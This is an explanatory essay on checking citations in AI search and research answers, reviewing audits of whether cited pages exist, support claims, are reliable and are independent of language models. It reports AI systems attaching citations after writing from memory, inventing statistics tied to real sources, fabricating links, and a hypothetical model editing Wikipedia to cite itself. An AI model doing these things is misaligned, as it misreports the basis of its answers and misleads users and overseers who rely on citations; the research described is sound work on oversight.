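# Checking an AI system's citations when the sources may be machine written

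## What does checking a citation establish?

A generative search engine searches the web, writes one answer from what it finds, and cites pages for it. ChatGPT with web search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity all work this way. A reader can open the page cited for a claim and compare the two. Many people now ask AI systems medical questions. In a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 29% of adults reported turning to AI chatbots for health information at least monthly. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 Google returned an AI answer to 58% of the health queries worldwide. Comparing an answer with its source is a sensible precaution, but the reader learns less from it if a language model also wrote the source.

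Forbes (2024) reported a case of this kind in which Perplexity, asked for alternatives to penicillin, cited a blog post from a clinic calling itself Penn Medicine Becker ENT & Allergy. The post lists cephalosporins, another family of antibiotics, as an option for people allergic to penicillin, but a few sentences later it advises the same people to avoid them. Two AI-text detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text, put the chance that the post was machine written at 100% and 94%. Penn Medicine told Forbes that it did not manage the site, and it remained unclear who did.

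A reader who opened that post to check a sentence about cephalosporins would have found the sentence, but probably no indication of who or what had written it. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, looked for a disclosure of AI use on 200 cited pages that a detector had flagged, and found none. Their audit also shows that the problem in the penicillin case did not end in 2024. The detector flagged all 41 pages that the engines had cited from one health site, biologyinsights.com. Copilot cited that site more often on health than any other flagged site.

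### From question to cited answer

The underlying technique is retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a language model retrieved documents to write from so that it doesn't have to rely on its training alone. The engine sends the user's question, or search queries of its own, to an index of the web. A fast, crude method selects candidate pages and a slower, better one ranks them. The engine then adds the top few to the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer.

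Companies don't publish the details of their commercial engines, but research systems show the mechanism plainly. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) split Wikipedia into passages of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, they retrieved 30 passages with BM25, a formula that scores the words a passage shares with the query. A neural ranking model reordered the 30, and the top five went to Command R+, a model Cohere built for this kind of work. Command R+ predicted which passages were relevant, chose which to cite, wrote the answer without citations, and then wrote it again with them. The ranking step therefore determined what the model read, and a passage in sixth place had no influence on the answer.

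Some AI systems write the answer from the model's memory and then search for pages that fit it. Others retrieve documents before writing but find the citations in a separate search afterwards. In both designs, the citation cannot record where the claim came from, because the system found the page after writing the claim. A model that writes its citation markers along with the answer, as Command R+ did, can at least cite what it used. Of the 2,848 answers that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected, 8.8% had no citations, which they read as a sign that the systems occasionally answer from training alone.

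### Citations as a means of oversight

The citations in early AI systems were meant as much for the people who graded the answers as for users. Developers train models partly by having raters compare two answers and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only to the extent that raters can tell which answer is better, and most of them cannot do that for a question about immunology. But they can often judge whether a given passage supports an answer.

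In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote. The system stored each quotation with the title and domain of its page, and the model composed its final answer from the question and the stored quotations. They argued for references because the truth of a claim can be hard to judge when the claim is technical, subjective or vague, but one can write a fairly unambiguous procedure for judging how well a set of sources supports it. Raters who follow such a procedure agree more often, and the training data improve.

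A rater read the question, then the first answer and its references. The rater scored how trustworthy each reference was and marked every claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on several scales and gave an overall preference. One comparison took about ten minutes, and two raters agreed 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues thought independent research would be too difficult and too subjective, so they did not require it. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

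WebGPT's raters considered the quality of the source, but only their overall preference was used in training, so their trust ratings could affect the model only by influencing that preference. The resulting model tended to choose decent sources, but not reliably. Its answer to a trick question about dreams, based on a poor page, was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also recognized that their scheme rewarded a model for choosing references that raters would find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represented the evidence.

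DeepMind's GopherCite followed within months. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a 280-billion-parameter model to support each answer with a quotation from a page that Google Search had returned. Software constrained the output so that the quotation matched the page word for word. Raters then judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable and on-topic reply in conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". They were told to mark an answer unsupported if they needed any further information to be convinced, or if they happened to know it was false.

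Although the wording mentions truth, the raters accepted many false answers. One test question asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and the raters marked this as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% counted as truthful and informative. The gap is surely smaller on ordinary questions, but the cause applies to them too. Menick and colleagues explain that their system treated its sources as trustworthy and passed documents to the model wherever they came from. They doubted that a list of approved sites would solve this, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list could cover every claim that people want to check.

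### Four questions

A check on a citation thus runs together several questions that need different evidence.

1. Does the page exist?
2. Does it support the claim? Support is the relation between a claim and a cited page when the page, read on its own, backs the claim.
3. Is it reliable? A page can back a claim perfectly and be wrong.
4. Is it independent of the model? Two sources are independent when an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely.

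The easiest thing to check is whether the cited source exists. Language models without a search component, including early versions of ChatGPT, often produced broken links and references to works nobody had written. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) still describes chatbots giving health answers whose footnotes lead nowhere. Clicking the link is enough to expose such a reference. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes some reading, and often enough it doesn't. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which the cited sources did not support one claim in nine. A careful reader can make both checks using only the answer and the cited page.

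Most of the evidence for a source's reliability and independence lies outside the cited page, in who runs the site, what other sources contain, and where the author got the information. If a page is independent of the model, learning that the model would have made a particular false claim from its training alone does not change the chance that the page contains that claim. If the chance goes up, the page and the model share a source of error, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Human sources have the same problem. Two newspapers that print the same agency report, for example, do not confirm each other.

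The penicillin post exists, and it contains a sentence recommending cephalosporins. That is enough to support the claim by the standard of GopherCite's raters, who saw a quotation and a title but not the whole page. The post is not reliable, because it contradicts itself within a few lines on a question of drug allergy and so cannot be trusted on that question, whoever wrote it. Whether it is independent depends on whether the detectors were right, and one of them belongs to GPTZero, which sells detection and ran the study behind the Forbes article. If the detectors were right, the reader was comparing one language model's prose with another's, and models trained on much the same text can share a mistake.

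An unreliable source can still be independent of language models. In *Second-Hand Hallucinations*, GPTZero's own account of the study, Tian describes a Perplexity answer that recommended the floating market at Cai Be in Vietnam, which closed for good after the pandemic began. GPTZero judged the cited page to be wholly machine written, and Tian calls the error a hallucination that Perplexity picked up second-hand. That may be so, but an old guidebook by a human author would contain the same mistake, and it would be independent of any language model. Conversely, a page written by a model can be accurate in every sentence and still add little to what the answering model would have written without it.

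Neither WebGPT's raters nor GopherCite's had to consider whether sources were independent, and in 2021 there was not much reason to ask them to. Nakano and colleagues did note that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to make itself a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce the trick if the model ever stumbled on it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low, since it could only send searches and follow existing links. The reference in their example would exist, support the claim and appear on a respected site, and its only defect would be that the model had written it.

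### Support and faithfulness

A reader might also think she is checking whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the model drew the claim from the cited page rather than attaching the page afterwards. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin, and cites a document that says so. The document supports the claim, but any large model has that fact from its training, and may have written the answer first and then searched for a passage to match. The reader can't tell which happened, because the answer and footnote are the same either way.

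To tell the two apart, researchers tamper with the documents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then pasted four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still available. They repeated this over many questions, planting words from the answer in passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. The citation moved for about one claim in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, one in eleven on a third, and one in thirty-five on a set based on web pages.

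Wallat and colleagues had found a far higher figure, 57%, with a similar test on Command R+. The two results are hard to compare because the models differed and because Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the model repeated its original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all cases. Both figures also measure how often a model cites unfaithfully when a test is designed to induce it, which is not quite how often its ordinary citations are unfaithful. Still, they establish that a well-formed citation to a real page need not show where the answer came from.

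A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited page to produce its answer. This matters less than one might expect to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, because a page that supports the claim is evidence for it however the page came to be cited. Faithfulness is therefore not among the four questions, but it is easy to confuse with independence. A faithful answer depends on its page, so if the page is wrong, the answer will be wrong too. Independence concerns whether the page itself contains errors because a model put them there or because its author relied on one.

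### Who does the checking

The checker may be a reader, a paid rater or another AI system, and some are better placed to check than others. WebGPT's raters had instructions, pay and ten minutes for the task. An ordinary reader has none of these, and may trust a claim because it has a footnote. In an experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, adding references to AI search results raised people's trust in the results even when the references were wrong.

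In research, automated checkers do most of the checking. The checker is usually a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, and researchers run it over thousands of pairs of claims and cited passages. GopherCite used a smaller language model that learned to predict the raters' judgements and helped choose which answer the user would see. It received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the document. A checker with those inputs can assess support, but it has almost no information about reliability and none about independence. It is also a language model. If models produced the answer, the page and the verdict, an error common to their training could pass through all three before a person could notice it.

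## How well do the citations in AI answers support the claims?

Researchers have measured support far more often than any other property of citations. They usually split an answer into sentences or single claims, pair each with the pages cited for it, and have a person or a language model judge whether those pages entail it, meaning that anyone who believes the pages must also believe the claim.

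Two scores summarise the judgements. Citation recall is the share of claims in the answer that are fully supported by their cited pages. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Pages that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889. | A | A |
| It was the centrepiece of a world's fair. | A, B | A |
| It is 330 metres tall. | B, C | B, C |
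| Painters recoat it about every seven years. | C | none |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1930. | none | none |

Citations support three of the five sentences, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support the sentences they are attached to, so precision is 67%. Deleting the two bad citations would raise precision to 100% without changing recall, so high precision may only mean that an engine cites sparingly. All five sentences are true, but neither score measures whether they are.

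Real answers are harder to score. A sentence may combine facts from two pages, neither of which supports it alone, so most measures of recall judge the pages together. Evaluators also have to decide which sentences need a citation. If a sentence states three facts and one is unsupported, scoring by sentence counts the whole sentence as a failure, while scoring by claim counts one failure in three. Much of the disagreement between published figures comes from choices like these.

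### The first audits

Rashkin and colleagues at Google (2021) standardised this judgement in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In their scheme, called attribution to identified sources, a rater first checks whether a sentence is intelligible in its context, then whether one could truthfully put "According to this source" in front of it. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) used these principles to compare designs for question-answering systems. It criticised the evaluation of GopherCite for covering only one system and explaining little about why raters had skipped some items.

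*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) is the audit that later work usually cites. Human raters judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The engines whose answers raters found more useful tended to have worse citations, perhaps because an engine that copies closely from a page cites accurately but answers the question less well.

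Human raters are slow and expensive. In the same year, Gao, Yen, Yu and Chen released ALCE, a benchmark in which models cite passages from fixed collections and a classifier judges the citations, so anyone can rerun the test on a new model. On its hardest questions, which came from a Reddit forum for plain explanations, even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support about half the time.

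CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a simpler test, whether AI systems could find the source of a text at all. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each of 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. The Tow Center chose excerpts that a Google search could trace within its first three results. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signalled any doubt in only 15 responses.

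This test measured identification, so a tool could fail it and still cite well when answering ordinary questions. The results still matter for tracing evidence, because several tools cited copies of an article on sites such as Yahoo News when the original was available, even when the AI company had a licensing deal with the original publisher.

Wu and colleagues at Stanford (2025) used SourceCheckup, an automated checker, to test whether the sources cited in medical answers supported them. Depending on the model, about 50% to 90% of responses contained at least one statement that their sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, this was true of nearly half of responses, but only about 30% of individual statements lacked full support. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, summarizes the result as showing that valid links did not ensure full support,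 even in models that retrieved documents.

### One product, two verdicts

The two largest recent audits both covered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, but their figures differ widely.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims, which is the one in nine that Petrova reported. Most of the unsupported claims (7.0% of all claims) were not mentioned on any cited page. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.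 For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another.

Two annotators rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and upheld 98, so the judging looks sound. The greater weakness is that the model couldn't read some of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues did not collect posts from YouTube, Reddit and other social platforms. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would drop to about 5.3%. Weather claims were also hard to check because forecasts had changed by the time the crawler reached the page. Still, even an 11% failure rate affects many answers, and only 42% of the overviews had support for every claim.

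In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,610 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, to Google over three days in September 2026. A classifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. After correcting for the classifier being stricter than people, they estimated the share at 56.7%, with a confidence interval from 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped its head. Google's AI overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages cited for that advice contained it.

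Another 20.8% of all the statements in these overviews were factual claims with no citation. If these were counted as failures, as they are when measuring recall, the supported share would fall to roughly 40%.

Yet health was the best category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with support for 95% of claims, although it rested on only 74 overviews. Trending searches are mostly a few words long, while the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a person's circumstances. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page the overview cited, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked at the citations attached to each statement. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Agnoli and colleagues got similar results when they kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer. The lower failure rate seems the better guide for someone looking up a fact in the news,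 while someone who types out a paragraph of symptoms should expect a rate closer to the higher one.

### Long reports

Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports with citations, which gives them more chances to make mistakes. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts its audit of each answer with two grids of statements against sources. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Where the grids differ, the answer has either cited a source that doesn't support the statement or left out one that does. The audit uses these grids in eight measures, which also cover faults such as overconfidence and one-sidedness. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The deep research modes were less overconfident and could cite thoroughly, but many of their statements still lacked support.

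Newer models did not do much better in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the consultancy PwC, had 14 models write research reports, then fetched each cited page and checked whether the link worked, the page was on the right topic, and the page supported the specific facts cited to it. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant. The cited page supported the facts for only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations.

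More searching lowered factual accuracy. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual accuracy score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, although the links still worked and were relevant. They suspect that a model with too much material starts to mix up which information came from which page.

The scoring is harsh on models that cite once per paragraph, because it requires a citation at the end of a passage to support every uncited sentence before it. Such a model loses marks for sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. This could lower scores generally, and could explain part of the decline if citations are also looser in reports based on more searching.

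A claim in such a report can be unsupported without being invented. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems in which several models divide the work. Some summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Hirsch and colleagues traced each unsupported sentence back through the chain, comparing each model's output with its input, to the step where the error first appeared.

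In AI-Q, 85% of the errors arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations, meaning claims that nothing in the material supported. In the rest, the model had the information but dropped the citation, gave an incomplete one, or relied on a note that had none. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that did not contain it. Such a citation looks better than a missing one to a reader who only checks that the link opens.

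Some of this is easy to fix. Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and recall over 50 queries rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving it extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes worked equally well. The gains were modest, not much larger than the standard errors, but the reports did not get worse.

### Supported but unfaithful

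Every audit so far would pass a citation that the model had attached as an afterthought, provided the page agreed with the claim. Wallat and colleagues designed a test to catch such citations. It assumes that adding an irrelevant document should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same.

Researchers took short phrases from Command R+'s answers, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and planted them in other documents. A phrase like that, with no sentence around it, is not evidence of anything. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

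The often-quoted 57% is therefore the worst of three conditions. Wallat and colleagues' abstract describes it as a share of citations, but it is the share of planted phrases that led the model to make a mistaken citation. The gap between 12% and 57% suggests that Command R+ matched words, but mostly within documents that were already on the right subject, where a mistaken citation is hardest for a reader to spot.

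No one outside Google can run this test on AI Overviews because researchers can't swap the documents. Agnoli and colleagues have some indirect evidence. They used a language model to grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria, and the grades for accuracy and completeness were unrelated to how well the citations supported the text. The 320 overviews without any citations scored as well as the others. One would expect this result if Gemini, the model behind the overviews, wrote mostly from memory and found pages to fit afterwards, but also if the pages themselves were out of date. Agnoli and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart.

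### Pages read but not cited

AI systems can also fail to cite pages they used. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared search logs with citations in 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' replies to the same question. Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten sites per question and cited five. After allowing for topic and length, Strauss and colleagues estimated that Sonar and Gemini each left about three relevant sites uncited in an average answer. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers.

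GPT-4o appeared to have almost no gap between the pages it logged and the pages it cited, but 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its log. Strauss and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was probably trimming the logs to the pages the model cited. They also had to assume that every logged page was relevant, so the gap they measured may include irrelevant pages.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in AI answers with the text of the pages that the searches returned. They used conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and 1,000 prompts that they ran themselves. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. Another 15% to 20% or more had no support in anything the search returned.

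An audit that checks only the cited pages counts a claim as a failure whether an uncited page supports it or nothing does, though claims with no support are more suspect. On a five-point scale of factual accuracy, a model acting as judge gave ChatGPT's claims an average of 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited page did, and 2.84 when nothing did. Still, a reader cannot inspect a page that the answer never names, and that page may be a government website or a content farm, a site that publishes cheaply produced text in bulk to earn advertising money or spread propaganda.

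### Links that lead nowhere

Fabricated links were a conspicuous problem in 2025. In the Tow Center's test, Grok 3 received 200 prompts and gave 154 citations that led to error pages. More than half of Gemini's responses cited fabricated or broken links. A dead link may once have worked, so *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as hallucinated if the archive had no copy. By that rule, the ten models tested, mostly from 2025, hallucinated 3% to 13% of their links, and Google's deep research agent had the highest rate. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed.

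The rate of hallucinated links now appears to be lower. Amani and colleagues used the same scheme and classed only 1% to 2% of cited links as hallucinated, both in the donated conversations and in their own tests, which included models released as late as May 2026. They used everyday prompts, while Rao and colleagues used research questions, so the prompts may explain some of the difference. The problem is also fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether a link is live, and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

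*GhostCite* (2026) had 13 models produce bibliographic references without links and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. Turning on web search made no consistent difference. A reader who gets only an author, title and year from a chatbot still has good reason to look the work up.

### What the scores take for granted

A page that supports the claim counts fully toward recall and precision, whoever wrote it. Some audits grade the sources separately. Xu and colleagues gave websites credibility scores based on ratings by experts and the public. The scores covered 60% of the overviews' references and could not distinguish between most pages on the same site. Claims from overviews with higher-scoring sources were not noticeably better supported.

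Agnoli and colleagues used a program to grade individual pages on marks of transparency, such as an author with credentials, a date, references and a disclosure of funding. Overviews that cited pages with more of these marks did very slightly worse against the doctors' criteria. The program could not check whether the author was real, so it would presumably have passed a page with an invented doctor's name and a recent date.

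*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites compete for citations, reports Xu and colleagues' 11% figure. It also reports that, in a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, a detector flagged as machine written about 16% of the cited pages it classified. The two figures come from separate audits of different answers, so they do not show how many of the claims that pass a support check rest on a page written by a model.

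## Do people open cited sources, and can they judge what they find?

Ordinary users open very few of the pages an AI answer cites, while auditors open all of them. Users who do open a page have to judge it much more quickly and less methodically than a research team would.

### How often people click

The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app record their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to result pages without a summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

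Pew had to reconstruct what people had seen by rerunning the searches in April, so some of the summaries may have differed. It also collected only the first three links in each summary and would have missed a click on a fourth. The Deep Dive (2025) quotes Google's complaint of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". A more serious problem is that Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, against 8% of searches of one or two words, and someone who asks a simple question may never have needed a link.

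In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the Pew data with a statistical model that adjusted for the wording and length of the search and for each person's habits. The odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when a summary was present. The researchers do not claim that the summaries caused the difference, because Google decided who saw them.

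An experiment has since provided causal evidence that Google's AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside sites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a two-week study with 1,065 Americans who had installed a Chrome extension. For one group, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Hardly anyone noticed the change. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews were hidden. On searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups clicked about equally often. Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them.

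Agarwal and Sen had a third group use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. These people clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google across all searches. Many of them dropped out, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Most of these clicks went to ordinary results. In a ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen say that citations inside overviews get about 8% of all clicks, but not whether that means all clicks on pages with an overview or all clicks on any results page. Combined with the other figures in their paper, the first reading gives roughly 3 citation clicks per 100 overviews and the second roughly 10. Both are higher than Pew's 1%, but even at the higher rate, people read at least nine in ten overviews without opening a cited page.

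People report clicking cited links more often than Pew observed. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. The survey counted people and Pew counted visits, so the figures need not match, but it is hard to see how a third of users could click often if only 1% of visits included a click.

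People who get news from chatbots may be more careful readers than those who use search engines. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that only 4% of respondents in 27 countries always or often clicked through to news sources from a chatbot, against 19% from a search engine. Most of that gap exists because few people get news from chatbots. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that 42% of those who do said they always or often clicked through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. They were also more likely than search engine users to say they clicked to verify the news or learn about its source. These figures are also self-reported, and they come from people with an unusual interest in news.

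### Citations that nobody opens

An unopened citation can still affect the reader. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) paid 303 people to ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own choosing and rate each answer for trustworthiness from 1 to 10. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer, shown as bracketed numbers that displayed the page's address when the participant moved the mouse over them. Some participants got valid citations, while others got random ones that the software took from the links it had found for earlier participants' questions.

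The label "valid" overstates what is known about the first kind of citation. GPT-4 wrote its answer without any sources, and the software then searched Google for that text and attached the top results. The researchers describe no check on whether those pages supported the answer. None of the citations in the experiment was faithful in the sense used here.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Answers whose random citations a participant had checked were trusted no more than answers without citations. Their average scores were 7.55 and 7.73 respectively, which was not a significant difference.

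Participants checked citations in only 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had at least one. Of the 197 people who were shown citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least one over their ten questions. Checking meant hovering over the citation number, so a check may have been only a glance at a web address or an accidental mouse movement. The share who read a page was presumably lower. Seeing the address is enough to spot a random link, such as a recipe site cited for a tax question, but it would hardly help someone spot a machine-written health page on a site with a plausible name.

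People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues suggest that doubt led people to check. That seems right, though seeing an irrelevant web address could equally have caused the doubt.

In the larger experiment on this question, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 Americans rate nine answers that Google's AI had written on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with references and others saw them without. References raised trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant but very small effect. It was larger among people without a college degree.

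For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also tested a version of the answer with one reference replaced by a broken link (five cases) or a link to an irrelevant page (two cases). Trust fell by 0.021 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. People who had references spent about six seconds longer on each question and clicked slightly more, but Li and Aral found no sign that they noticed the bad ones, even on the first question, where they took the most time. Ding and colleagues did find a penalty for bad citations, but every link their participants saw was random, while Li and Aral replaced only one per answer.

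In *Search Arena* (2025), people chose between two AI answers to a question and tended to prefer the one with more citations (the coefficient for number of citations was 0.209). This doesn't prove that the links caused the preference, because models that take in more search results cite more pages and may also write better answers. Ding and colleagues set the number of citations themselves and found no gain from using five instead of one. Either way, a developer who trains a model on votes like these will reward it for adding links.

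### Can readers recognise machine-written text?

A reader who opens a cited page might hope to tell from the prose whether a language model wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested whether people can do this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, using 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. Language models wrote the other half, each from the headline, subtitle and length of one of the human articles, so that each pair covered the same subject.

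Four of the participants never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. On a first batch of 60 articles, they identified 56.7% of the machine-written ones and mislabeled 51.7% of the human-written ones as machine-written. This was barely better than chance, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used language models for editing or copywriting, identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled 4% of the human-written ones.

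Suppose that 16% of cited pages are machine written, the share that a detector flagged in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos. If an inexperienced reader judges that a page is machine written, the probability that she is right is 17%, barely higher than for a page picked at random. For one of the experienced readers, the probability would be 82%.

Inexperienced readers took any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of machine writing. They also expected human writers to make fewer grammatical mistakes than models, but humans make more. Experienced readers knew the particular words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

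The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a result that only the best of the study's automatic detectors matched. But people usually read alone, and the individual readers were less reliable. One caught at least 86% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model at the time. When the researchers told o1-pro to write more like a person, that reader caught none of its articles. Another reader mistook 30% of the human-written articles in one batch for machine-written ones.

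These readers were also specially selected. Russell and colleagues found one nearly perfect participant in their first group, then recruited four more people with a similar background. The models date from 2024, and each article was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, while many web pages mix the two. Still, it seems that practice helps a great deal and that most readers of AI answers lack it. Correctly identifying a page as human or machine written also doesn't establish whether it is accurate.

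### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers spend little time on the prose of an unfamiliar page. They leave it and look up what others say about its publisher and its claim, a habit called lateral reading. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) observed 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates assessing unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site and were often misled by a professional design, an official-looking logo or a respectable domain name. The fact-checkers opened new tabs almost immediately and reached sounder conclusions in less time.

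Schools can teach lateral reading. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) compared high-school classes that had six 50-minute lessons in the method with matched classes that did not. Among the 499 students in the study, those who had the lessons became significantly better at judging online material. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) tested a much smaller intervention, a pop-up that recommended the fact-checkers' techniques. In two online experiments with 5,387 people, the pop-up improved people's judgement of scientific claims when they did not know the source.

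Readers usually don't know the source of a machine-written page, and the method has an advantage here because they don't have to decide who or what wrote the text. Penn Medicine's statement that it did not manage the site was reason enough to distrust the penicillin post, even for readers who knew nothing about antibiotics and had no opinion about the prose.

Looking up the claim is less reliable. If a reader searches for cephalosporins and penicillin allergy and language models wrote several of the results, those pages may not be independent of one another.

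Before machine-written pages were common, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues ran five experiments in which people searched the web while judging recent news articles (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2024). Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, and the effect was concentrated among those whose search engine had returned low-quality pages. Mass-produced machine-written text could fill search results with low-quality pages on many more topics.

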